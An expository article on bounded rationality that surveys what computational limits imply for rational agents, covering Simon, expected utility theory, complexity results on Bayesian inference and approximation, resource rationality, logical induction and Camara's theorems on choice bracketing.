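# Which behavioural regularities follow from computational bounds on any rational agent

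## What does it mean for behaviour to follow from a computational bound?

A computational bound is a limit on the time, memory or information processing that an agent can use for a decision. Every person, animal, firm and computer program has such limits. Since the 1950s, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to work out what these limits imply for an otherwise sensible agent. The usual name for the subject, bounded rationality, comes from the economist Herbert Simon.

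In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized the decision-maker in economists' models. This "economic man" knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and has enough "skill in computation" to find the best option open to him. Simon wanted to replace him with an agent that has the kind of knowledge and computing capacity organisms actually have. According to McSweeney, in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (2010), the phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*.

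Simon began by noting that an organism choosing by the classical rules must attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either what each option will lead to or how probable each result is. He saw no evidence that anyone does this in situations of any complexity. His own evidence was mostly introspection, and he admitted that people might decide better unconsciously than consciously. His one hard figure came from chess, where sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. Simon took two middle-game positions and looked for moves that led to a clearly won position, checking the opponent's replies. He needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

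Simon's more lasting step was to include the limit in the problem. He argued that part of what economists call the environment lies within the skin of the organism. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, and it would be odd to call the animal irrational for not running faster. Its computing capacity restricts it in the same way. The rational thing to do therefore depends on the brain or computer that has to do it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's limits to both human and artificial agents.

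### The ideal agent

The standard account of what the unlimited agent would do is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the agent's point of view. To find the expected utility of an option P, multiply the utility u of each possible outcome x<sub>i</sub> by its probability p<sub>i</sub>, and add up the results:

V(P) = Σ p<sub>i</sub> · u(x<sub>i</sub>)

The ideal agent picks the option with the highest V. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two bets that each either lose €10 or win €20. The chance of losing is one half in the first bet and two thirds in the second. If utility equals money, the first bet is worth €5 on average and the second €0, so the agent takes the first.

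An agent can count as an expected-utility maximiser without consciously doing these sums. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that it qualifies if its preferences meet three conditions. First, it can compare any two options, and its preferences never form a cycle. Second, if it ranks P above Q and Q above R, some gamble between P and R is as good to it as Q. Third, if it prefers P to Q, mixing both with the same third option in the same proportion doesn't change that preference. An agent that meets these conditions has coherent preferences, and it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function u.

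Coherence in this sense does not account for the effort of computing, because the theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person must calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

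### Time, memory and information

Time is the most familiar bound. A shopper with ten minutes before closing cannot compare every possible basket of groceries. Memory is another bound. A patient whose doctor asks how often she had headaches this year has only a rough impression and answers from that. A third bound is on information processing. A driver who passes a crowded road sign at speed takes in only one or two of the names on it, even though the whole sign is in plain view and he has nothing to remember.

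The theory of time bounds comes from computer science, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the length n of its description. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning at most Cn<sup>k</sup> steps for fixed numbers C and k. At a billion steps a second and with n at 100, a method that takes n² steps finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 40 trillion years.

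Some problems seem to have only slow methods. Suppose a host has 100 possible guests and a list of conditions: at least one of the two cousins must come, Ann comes only if Bob or Carol does, Bob will not come if Dan does, and so on. Checking a proposed guest list against the conditions is quick, but finding one that meets them all may mean going through a large share of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible lists. NP is the family of yes-or-no problems where a proposed proof of "yes" is quick to check, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in that family. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, was still unproven at the end of August 2026, when *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) relied on it. Many results about bounded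 agents hold only if it is true.

Tractability is a rough measure of whether a method keeps working as problems grow, and Liu points out what it leaves out. A polynomial-time method with a huge constant factor can be useless in practice, while an exponential-time one may be quick on small problems. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, so this year's guest list may be easy even though the host's problem is hard in general.

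The standard model of a small memory is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states that moves between them as inputs arrive. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. If someone puts in five coins, it still lets only one person through, because neither state records how many coins were inserted. An automaton with more states can keep track of more, but there are always different histories it cannot tell apart. Speed does not remove this limit, so an automaton that reacts instantly may still be unable to do what a slower machine with a notebook does easily.

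The usual model of information processing is a communication channel with limited capacity that connects the state of the world to the agent's action. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) represents this limit as a penalty on the information the agent uses. With no penalty the agent optimises perfectly, with a very large penalty it acts out of habit, and real agents fall in between.

### Three ways to model a bound

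In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should maximise expected utility, taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating. This is a natural answer to Savage, since the person betting on a digit of π can stop calculating when the digit is no longer worth the effort. Savage suspected, but could not prove, that any such repair would lead to paradox. In chess with a time limit for each move, Good's player should analyse exactly those positions that lead to the best choice before time runs out. But Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that working out which positions those are also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem of choosing a move.

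Their own proposal was to stop grading single decisions and grade programs. An agent, in their account, is a machine M running a program l in some set of environments **E**. The machine can run only the programs in its language L<sub>M</sub>. Write V(l, M, **E**) for the average utility of what happens when M runs l there. The agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L<sub>M</sub>

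that is, if no other program the machine could run would do better on average. Thinking time needs no separate price here. A program that thinks too long acts too late, and its score already reflects that.

In chess, a perfectly rational player always makes the move that maximises its expected points under tournament rules. A personal computer cannot play like this. It can run a program that searches every line to the end of the game and then makes the right move, but the program might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and would lose on time. Suppose the computer has eight megabytes of program memory, or 2<sup>26</sup> bits. There are then 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> possible programs, a number with some 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but because the list is finite, at least one has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters.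 Russell and Subramanian's standard is this best score, which some program on the machine is certain to achieve, although they did not claim to know which one. No such certainty exists for perfect rationality.

The economist Modibo Camara assumes much less in *Tractable Choice* (2023), which separates what people can do from what they will do. Economists disagree about how people behave when a problem is too hard for them, but they don't need a theory of that behaviour to rule out predicted choices that nobody could make. So the model's one restriction is that some algorithm must be able to produce the agent's choices in polynomial time. It doesn't penalize the agent for thinking or assume that the agent thinks well.

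Camara argues that computational bounds can constrain human choice even if people are not computers. If someone reliably made choices that are NP-hard to compute, we could encode other hard problems as menus, observe what the person picks, and so solve problems that no known algorithm can solve efficiently. That would be a remarkable discovery about people. Camara also answers critics of worst-case analysis. Suppose a method takes a minute on 99% of cases and a year on the rest, and an agent uses it but gives up after a minute and settles for something worse. This behaviour is sensible and tractable, but it is not rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that the critics disagree with the definition of rationality, and he seems right. However, this means that "no bounded agent can be rational here" is often a claim about rare cases.

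### From machines to minds

Psychologists adopted bounded optimality as a theory of human thinking and called it resource rationality. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) models behaviour as the best use of limited cognitive resources. Lieder and Griffiths were reacting to a habit in their field of attributing mistakes to "bounded rationality" without saying what the limit was or how it produced the mistake. Infinitely many mental mechanisms fit such an explanation, but far fewer fit if we assume the mind uses its resources as well as it can.

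To derive a prediction from a computational bound, a researcher has to specify the machine and its limits, the environment it has adapted to, and the utility it serves, as Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) set out in *Computational Rationality*. The researcher then solves for the best program the machine can run and compares its behaviour with what people do. This approach assumes that evolution and learning have done all or most of the optimising in people, not that people search through every program their brains could run. Other researchers represent the limit as a cost. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as including the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function, for both human and artificial minds.

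Whether a behaviour is optimal depends on the environment. Lewis and colleagues cite an argument by John Anderson and Lael Schooler that forgetting is optimal because the chance of needing a piece of information falls predictably over time. The same forgetting looks like a defect in a memory experiment, where the experimenter is equally likely to ask for any item.

### What the conclusions rest on

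An argument that a regularity follows from a computational bound may also depend on other premises, which are worth checking. A conclusion that needs few premises applies to many kinds of agent. Each additional premise usually makes the prediction more definite but excludes some agents.

A few results need only the bound and a conjecture such as P ≠ NP. Liu considers an agent that knows exactly how a signal arises, for instance how a firm's condition and accounting practices produce its published report, and must choose the best action after seeing the signal. If P ≠ PP, which is a safer conjecture than P ≠ NP because it follows from it, no tractable procedure chooses correctly for every such process and every signal, unless one action is best in every state of the world. This applies to a person, a bank or a language model, however well designed. But we can't predict from this result which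 signals the agent will misread or what it will do when it misreads them.

If we also assume that a bounded agent has coherent preferences, we can draw positive conclusions about its behaviour. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves that an agent whose choices are both tractable and coherent must use some form of choice bracketing, which means making related decisions separately instead of as one large decision. The theorem doesn't apply to incoherent agents, and Camara also shows that a bounded agent can sometimes serve its own goals better with rules of thumb that no utility function would explain. Assuming coherence therefore excludes behaviour that a bounded agent can have good reason to adopt, even though the assumption looks harmless for an ideal agent.

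Most explanations in psychology also assume that the agent makes the best possible use of its resources. Simon doubted this from the start. He wrote that if an organism knew how much effort its searches took, one could calculate how persistent it ought to be, but in general it does not know. This ignorance was his reason for studying simpler rules such as satisficing, in which the agent takes the first acceptable option it finds. He also thought that the shortcuts organisms use may not be the best even for their own level of computing power. Bounded optimality avoids part of this objection, because a well-adapted program need not contain any estimate of the effort its computations take. But something must still have adapted the program, which is plausible for an animal's foraging or for software that engineers have tuned for years, and much less so for a person's first week in a new job.

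Many of the sharpest predictions depend on a particular cost or environment as well as on the bound. In an example from Russell and Subramanian, a machine has three procedures for the same task, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds away, the best program runs the slowest procedure and earns 0.7. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and that an unfinished procedure earns nothing. The slowest procedure then finishes in time in only 30% of cases and is worth 0.21 on average, while the 5-second procedure finishes half the time and is worth 0.25. The machine, its bound, its goal and the assumption that it runs the best program available are the same in both cases. Someone who watched it only under the random deadline might wrongly conclude that limited machines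 prefer quick, mediocre answers, when the same machine would run its slowest procedure if it knew the deadline was 8 seconds away.

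## Which demands of ideal rationality can no bounded agent meet?

The conclusions that follow from the computational bound alone are mostly about what no limited agent can do. An ideally rational agent must turn evidence into probabilities and know everything that follows from its beliefs. If the usual conjectures of computer science are true, no agent with limited time can do either in every case, although it may come close in the cases it meets.

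### Updating beliefs

Under Bayes' rule, an agent that receives evidence raises the probability of each state of the world that made the evidence likely and lowers the others. This takes a few seconds with two states and known likelihoods, but it gets harder when the evidence depends on many things. Computer scientists describe such cases with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. For example, smoking affects the chances of several diseases, and each disease affects the chances of several symptoms. The diagram may fit on a page, but finding the probability of one disease given the symptoms can require adding up probabilities over every combination of values of the remaining variables.

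In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. The problem of the host with 100 possible guests and a list of conditions can be turned into such a network. A separate coin toss decides whether each guest comes, one variable per condition records whether the resulting list meets it, and a last variable is true if the list meets them all. The probability that this last variable is true is above zero exactly when an acceptable guest list exists, so anyone who can compute it can solve the host's problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation can be NP-hard too. An estimate guaranteed to be within 10% of the true probability must still be zero if no acceptable list exists and positive if one does, so it would also solve the host's problem.

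Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, as Camara does, that anyone who reliably chose as if they had done these calculations would have solved the intractable problem. They therefore reject as a "false defence" the reply, common among economists, that people only have to choose as if they did the calculations. They also object that if beliefs are only a way of describing choices, an outsider can't tell an agent that its beliefs are misguided or that it could learn faster.

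### Acting on a signal

An agent can act well without exact probabilities. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 4 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 1 in rain and 4 in dry weather. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 25%, so the agent only has to know whether the chance is above or below 25%. If P ≠ PP, Liu's theorem about signals implies that no tractable rule can determine even this in general, because neither action is best in both kinds of weather. This holds even though the states, actions, utilities and prior probabilities are all fixed and may be few.

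The proof turns a counting problem into a decision. Applied to the umbrella, it works like this. Rain and dry weather are equally likely in advance, and a weather station either beeps or stays silent. Each morning the station draws one of the host's 2<sup>100</sup> guest lists at random and checks it against the conditions. If the list breaks a condition, the station beeps with probability 20% when rain is coming and 80% when it is not. If the list meets every condition, those probabilities are 30% and 70%. The agent knows all this but hears only the beep. Write z for the share of guest lists that meet the conditions. Bayes' rule then gives

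P(rain | beep) = 0.2 + 0.1z

This is above 25% exactly when z is above one half, so to decide about the umbrella, the agent must work out whether most of the possible guest lists are acceptable. Problems of deciding whether most candidates work are among the hardest in the family PP. Liu adds a small correction so that z never equals one half.

A similar construction is possible in any decision problem where no action is best in every state, because the best action must change somewhere as beliefs change. The difficulty comes from the precision needed, not the number of signals, since the station sends only two. One more or one fewer guest list changes the chance of rain by less than one part in 10<sup>31</sup>, but that can be enough to move it across the boundary.

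This version of the theorem is weak for practical purposes, though. When the chance of rain is that close to 25%, the two actions are worth almost the same, and even at 20% or 30% the wrong choice earns only about 6% less than the best one. Liu therefore also asks what fraction of the best expected payoff a tractable rule can guarantee after every signal.

How much a tractable deterministic rule can guarantee depends on what the agent could get by ignoring the signal. Always taking the umbrella earns 100% of the best payoff in rain and 75% in dry weather, so it guarantees 75%. Always leaving it at home guarantees only 25%. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic rule guarantees more than 75%.

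If such a rule existed, the host could use it to solve his problem. He writes two versions of the problem, one with Ann coming and one without her. He then imagines a station that draws a random list for the other guests. The station beeps in rain if the list solves the first version, and in dry weather if it solves the second. If the rule prescribes taking the umbrella after a beep, the beep can't be proof of dry weather, since the umbrella would then earn only 75%. So the second version can't be the only one with a solution, and the host can safely drop it. If the rule prescribes leaving the umbrella at home, he can likewise drop the first version. Either way, he has settled whether Ann comes. He does the same for each remaining guest, and after 100 rounds he has one complete list, which he checks. If it fails, no acceptable list exists.

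Choosing at random raises the threshold somewhat. An agent that takes the umbrella with probability three quarters averages 81.25% of the best payoff in either kind of weather, again without listening to the station. Liu shows that guaranteeing more than the best such mixture does is also intractable, assuming a conjecture closely related to P ≠ NP.

The agent could also settle for doing well on average over signals, rather than after every signal. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, always taking the umbrella earns 3.5 on average, which is 87.5% of the 4 that a perfectly informed agent earns. Again, no tractable rule guarantees a larger share of an ideal agent's earnings for every possible source. The proof assumes BPP ≠ SZK, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Computer scientists believe it partly because several encryption systems would be unsafe if it were false. The proof uses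 sources whose signals either reveal the weather almost perfectly or carry almost no information about it, and the hard problem is telling these two kinds of source apart.

### When sampling is enough

Liu does find one general case in which an agent benefits from using the signal. An agent that knows how a source works can simulate it many times for rain and many times for dry weather, count how often each signal appears, and treat the counts as the true probabilities. The number of simulations it needs grows linearly with the number of different signals the source can send. In the umbrella problem with ten possible signals, Liu's formula gives about 6,400 simulations for each kind of weather to be 99% sure of a rule that earns at least 95% of the ideal agent's average payoff. With 100 signals, it gives about 39,000. The method fails for a source whose signals are strings of 100 bits, because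 there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible signals and the agent would never have simulated almost any of the ones it actually received.

Sampling therefore works when there are few possible signals, the agent accepts a small loss, and it only needs to do well on average with high probability. All three conditions matter, since the beeping station sends only two signals and still no rule can succeed after each of them. Bossaerts and colleagues object more broadly that in many decisions random sampling combined with Bayes' rule is an ineffective way to reduce uncertainty, because the agent's ignorance is not about chance. If only one of 2<sup>100</sup> guest lists is acceptable, the host would learn almost nothing from a lifetime of drawing random lists, while a methodical search that uses the conditions may find the right one within hours.

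### The limits of approximation

In Liu's problem, the agent can get no better guarantee than the one it gets by ignoring the signal. In many other problems, effort improves the guarantee, up to a limit. Suppose a manager wants to divide 200 employees between two offices so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. This is the Max Cut problem, which is NP-hard. If the manager tosses a coin for each employee, she separates half of the quarrelling pairs on average. A method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995 achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. It uses semidefinite programming to replace each either-or choice with an arrow that can point in any direction, solves this easier problem, and then sorts the arrows into two groups with a random cut.

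For a long time nobody knew whether a cleverer method could guarantee more. The answer depended on a conjecture that Subhash Khot made in 2002. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes the problem as colouring the points of a network under rules that fix, for any colour at one end of a link, the colour at the other. If all the rules are compatible, a colouring that satisfies them is easy to find by colouring one point, following the rules outward, and starting again with another colour if they clash. Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard as soon as a few rules conflict. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the conjecture, produced by AI. In the form given by *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the theorem covers any two levels of success, however far apart. With enough colours, for instance, it is NP-hard to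 tell a network where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from one where no colouring satisfies more than 1%.

This matters for bounded agents because, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is now known to be NP-hard for a whole range of optimization problems. Prasad Raghavendra had shown much earlier that the Unique Games Conjecture would imply this. According to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), this meant that one method would give the best guarantee for a host of different problems, so none of them would need special ingenuity. Aaronson also quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who reports that OpenAI proved the limits for Max Cut and other constraint problems without using the conjecture.

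If P ≠ NP, no manager, computer program or brain can quickly find a division that is sure to reach 88% of the best possible for every set of employees. The advice to settle for a good approximation is therefore sound for a bounded agent only up to a definite point. The same limit applies to very different agents, but the theorem doesn't predict which quarrelling colleagues will end up in the same office.

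### Are typical problems this hard?

The results so far concern guarantees that must hold in every case, but agents do not face every case. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard. Yet in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts. By June 2003 others knew that no route could be shorter than his by more than 69 units out of 855,597, less than a hundredth of one percent. Proving that his was the shortest took them until May 2004 and about 85 years of processor time. A salesman following Helsgaun's route in 2003 would have behaved exactly like the ideal agent, though he could not yet have known that the route was the shortest.

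The boundary between hard and easy also moves a little as methods improve. Many researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed for the host's problem grows exponentially with the number of guests, even if each condition mentions at most three of them. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. UA.News reports in *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* that OpenAI's algorithm can even count all the acceptable lists in less than exponential time. The umbrella decision depended on a count of this kind. But less than exponential time can still be more than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open and Liu's theorems are unaffected. A month later Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that computing the permanent, a sum closely related to counting, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. But an ordinary program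 can do more than add and multiply, so nobody yet knows whether counting problems have polynomial-time solutions, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) point out in *VP ≠ VNP*. Liu's theorem about exact choice depends on the conjecture that they don't.

Liu accepts the critic's main point because many sources have structure that makes the likelihoods easy to compute. Liu leaves to further research how often hard cases arise in economic life.

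Hard cases are typical, however, in an environment containing somebody who wants them to be. Suppose a company decides whether to make a takeover bid and publishes the decision in encrypted form. You know the encryption method and the public key, and only one of the two decisions could have produced the message, so an ideal agent would know the decision for certain. But if the encryption is secure, you learn nothing useful from practically every message the company could send. Liu suggests a less dramatic version, in which a sender designs its signals so that a limited reader finds the important part hard to extract. The worst-case theorems therefore have little bearing on a hiker reading the clouds, but more on an investor reading a report written by people who hope she will misread it.

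### Not knowing what follows from one's beliefs

Savage's bettor, who has to calculate a remote digit of π, faces a demand that philosophers call logical omniscience. The ideal agent must give probability 1 to every logical truth and never consider a statement more likely than something that follows from it. "No guest list meets all these conditions" is a logical truth for some sets of conditions, and an agent that could always tell which ones would have solved another NP-hard problem. The demand is even harder to meet for mathematics as a whole, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program, however slow, can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Bossaerts and colleagues add that even listing the possible states of the world, and checking that no two can hold together, may take a lot of logical work.

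An agent that falls short of ideal rationality can lose money for certain. Suppose someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of π will buy or sell for €1 a ticket that pays €10 if the digit is 7. Although that price looks reasonable, a bookmaker who has looked up the digit can profit by buying or selling the ticket. The agent's loss is certain because the digit could not have been different. No bounded agent can protect itself against every such bet, but it can avoid cruder ones that it can detect with simple arithmetic. For example, if it would sell the ticket on 7 for €1 and a matching ticket on "not 7" for €8, anyone can buy both for €9 and collect €10.

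The two bets differ in how much the bookmaker has to compute. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, bases a weaker standard on this difference. Each day the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for statements of mathematics, and a share pays 1 if its statement is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is any program that decides each day, in polynomial time, which shares to buy and sell at the current prices. A trader exploits the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent meets the standard if no trader exploits it.

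Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can price mathematical statements so that no fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Each day the program finds prices at which a combination of many traders has almost nothing to gain. Such prices always exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. Much of ordinary rationality follows from this result. The prices converge, and their limits obey the rules of probability. If a fast program can list a series of true statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even when the proofs take far longer to find. For remote digits of π that no fast trader can predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%, since traders could otherwise profit from the difference.

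The program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe for meeting this standard is far slower than the traders it guards against, so an agent with only a trader's resources cannot run it. But the standard is lax in the short term, because its guarantees hold in the long run and put no useful limit on how unreasonable the prices may be before then.

Logical induction also concerns beliefs, and it is hard to extend to action. If an agent underestimates an option's reward, it never takes the option, so nothing corrects the estimate. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore judges agents by the rewards they receive. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, and in each it picks an option and states the reward it expects. It competes with hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and predict its reward.

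Oesterheld and colleagues require that the agent not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If an efficient hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must also keep testing that hypothesis by acting on it. The agent may go on ignoring it at other times only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis predicted.

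Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 5 cents and a ticket that pays €1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. It must learn to take the ticket, which is worth about 10 cents when nobody can compute the digit quickly. If some of the digits turn out to be easy to compute, a hypothesis that computes them will earn the rewards it predicts, and the agent must learn to earn as much. An agent that meets this standard and normally earns less than the maximum reward can never stop experimenting altogether, because some hypothesis always predicts the maximum, but its experiments may become very rare. This behaviour is reasonable for an agent that faces similar decisions again and again and can recover from a bad result. The theory gives little guidance to someone who must make a single irreversible choice.

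### Incoherent probability judgments

People break the rules of probability even in cases that need almost no computation. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. NP-hardness can't explain this, because it is easy to check that a part is no larger than the whole. Any explanation based on bounded resources has to involve a more specific limit.

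One candidate is the number of examples a person can call to mind. In *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020), Zhu, Sanborn and Chater propose that people judge a probability by imagining or remembering a few cases and counting. A count from so few cases is unreliable: someone who remembers three dry days should not conclude that rain is impossible. In the model, people therefore adjust their estimate towards 50%, which makes individual estimates more accurate on average. In one version, a person who finds S examples of an event among N cases reports its probability as (S + 1)/(N + 2).

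Suppose you recall ten January days, of which two were wet and windy and one was wet and calm. You would put "wet and windy" at 3/12 and "wet and calm" at 2/12, which add up to 42%, but "wet" at only 4/12, or 33%. The parts add up to more than the whole because you have adjusted both parts upward but the whole only once. The model also predicts that people will be coherent where the adjustments cancel. For example, the probabilities of "wet" and "windy", minus those of "wet and windy" and "wet or windy", should come to zero. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014) reports this pattern. People's answers averaged close to zero for combinations in which the biases cancel and deviated systematically for others. The paper attributes the pattern to random errors in reading memory. Such errors produce the same averages as the model, so the pattern alone does not show that people are making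 good use of a small sample.

The Linda problem is harder to explain. If people sample equally many cases for both descriptions, chance should make them rank the feminist bank teller higher at most about half the time, far less often than the 85% observed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people sample fewer cases for a combination of events, which pulls their estimate of its probability more strongly towards 50%. For example, the average estimate is 12.5% with ten cases for a 5% event, but 27% with two cases for a 4% event. This would produce the error, but it requires an extra assumption. Tversky and Kahneman instead proposed that people judge how well a description fits Linda, which involves no sampling.

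Language models have made similar errors. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked several models for the probabilities of related events. The answers were often inconsistent with one another, and they deviated in the same directions as people's. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the answers varied most for events of middling probability and least near 0% and 100%, as estimates from a small random sample would. They connect this to the way the models generate text, which can resemble Bayesian inference followed by sampling. But the models were also trained on human writing and may have picked up human habits from it. These models are now several generations old, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to current models.

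## Must an agent that is both coherent and fast decide things separately?

Mistakes like the one about Linda involve no hard computation, so an agent might learn to avoid them. Camara proves that an agent whose choices are both fully coherent and tractable must use choice bracketing, because only preferences of a special form allow its choices to be both.

In Camara's model, the agent chooses a bundle with many parts, each with an uncertain outcome. For example, an investor might have to pick one of two assets for each of 100 accounts. A single event may determine what several assets pay, so the parts can be correlated. The menu lists what each asset pays in each event, so its wording is never obscure, but 100 two-way choices make 2<sup>100</sup> possible portfolios. The agent may use any polynomial-time algorithm, but it must handle every menu of this kind and every choice between two bundles.

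Theorem 1 covers an agent with symmetric preferences, meaning that it doesn't care which part of the bundle an outcome comes from. If P ≠ NP, this agent can be both coherent and tractable only if its utility is a sum with one term for each part:

u(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = f(x<sub>1</sub>) + … + f(x<sub>n</sub>)

The investor's problem is easy if she is maximizing the expected value of a sum, because that equals the sum of the expected values, however the parts are correlated. She can therefore evaluate the two assets in each account and take the better one. With 200 evaluations, she finds the best of the 2<sup>100</sup> portfolios. Her choice in one account never depends on her choice in another, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

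For any other symmetric utility function, a fast way of choosing would also solve an NP-hard problem. One example is an agent that can use only its largest payment, like someone who can eat one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. Suppose the host with the 100 possible guests can't meet all his conditions and wants to meet as many as possible. Each condition has the form "Ann comes or Bob stays away", and either decision is enough to meet it. This problem, MAX 2-SAT, is NP-hard. The host can turn it into a menu by offering the agent a choice between two tickets for each guest, one for inviting the guest and one for leaving them out. He then draws a condition at random, and a ticket pays €1 if its decision meets that condition. Since the agent gains nothing from a second euro, it picks the tickets that make at least one payment most likely. Its tickets therefore give the host a guest list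 that meets as many conditions as possible.

Theorem 1 implies that an investor who cares only about her total income, and dislikes risk to it, can't maximise expected utility on every menu in polynomial time. If her utility is a sum, an extra euro in one account is worth the same to her whatever the other accounts pay. Since only the total matters to her, an extra euro must then be worth the same whether she is rich or poor. That makes her risk neutral, so she values an even chance of €2,000 exactly as much as €1,000 for certain.

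She could avoid risk and stay coherent if she cared about more than the total. Suppose her utility is the sum of the square roots of what each account pays. She then avoids risk in each account, but she would rather receive €50 in each of two accounts than €190 in one. Camara counts such preferences as rational, while noting that someone who holds them may be ignoring that money is interchangeable.

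### When some decisions are linked

Most preferences are not symmetric, since goods such as apples and winter coats are not interchangeable. Camara's example is a consumer who chooses where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat. Once she knows where she will live, she can consider sunscreen and coats separately. But she can't decide on the coat first, because if the shops have no sunscreen she may prefer a colder city, where she will need a coat. She can instead make a shopping plan for each city and then compare the cities with their plans. With 10 cities and 100 products that she can either buy or not, this takes about 2,000 evaluations.

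Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing. The agent works through its decisions in some order and plans each one as a function of the few later decisions that affect it. To describe the preferences that allow this, Camara draws a graph with a point for each decision and links two points if the value of one outcome depends on the other. In the example, sunscreen and coats are each linked to location but not to each other. The Hadwiger number of the graph is the number of points in the largest fully linked graph that can be made from it by erasing points or links and merging linked points.

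For the consumer this number is 2, however many products she buys, because the most she can get is a city linked to one product. For someone who considers cereal, milk and jam together but everything else separately, it is 3. If all n decisions affect one another, it is n. Preferences are Hadwiger separable if the number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. When preferences are symmetric, either all pairs are linked or none are, which is why Theorem 1 allows only a sum.

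Camara proves that an agent with Hadwiger separable preferences can maximise expected utility in polynomial time if it faces a separate menu for each decision, can compute its utility quickly, and knows beforehand which decisions are linked. The proof does not rely on any conjecture.

The converse is now less secure. Camara's proof that a coherent and tractable agent must have Hadwiger separable preferences assumes a strengthened form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026 also refuted the stronger form, so the logarithmic limit on the Hadwiger number is no longer proven. The same proof still supports a weaker result, which rules out preferences whose Hadwiger number grows like a fixed power of n, such as √n. This result assumes only that no polynomial-time method solves the host's original problem, even with a crib sheet of moderate length for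 each number of guests. So a fast, coherent agent still can't have preferences in which large numbers of decisions affect one another, but it may be able to have slightly more links between decisions than Camara allowed.

### When coherence costs too much

An agent's real goal may not have this form. The agent can still make coherent choices by acting on a simpler utility function, but Camara shows that doing so can serve its real goal very poorly.

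The following example is adapted from the proof. An investor has 98 accounts and wants to maximise the expected square root of her total income. In each account she chooses between two assets, whose payments depend on a spin of a wheel with 100 numbers. One pays €1 if the wheel stops at that account's own number, from 1 to 98, and the other pays €1 if it stops at 99 or 100. If she considers each account separately, she always takes the second asset, because a 2% chance of €1 is better than a 1% chance. She then has a 2% chance of €98 and otherwise gets nothing, so her expected square root is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. If she took the second asset in one account and the first in all the others, she would have a 99% chance of €1, which gives 0.99. Deciding separately therefore gives her a fifth of the best possible value. With 9,998 accounts and a wheel with 10,000 numbers, it would give her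 about a fiftieth.

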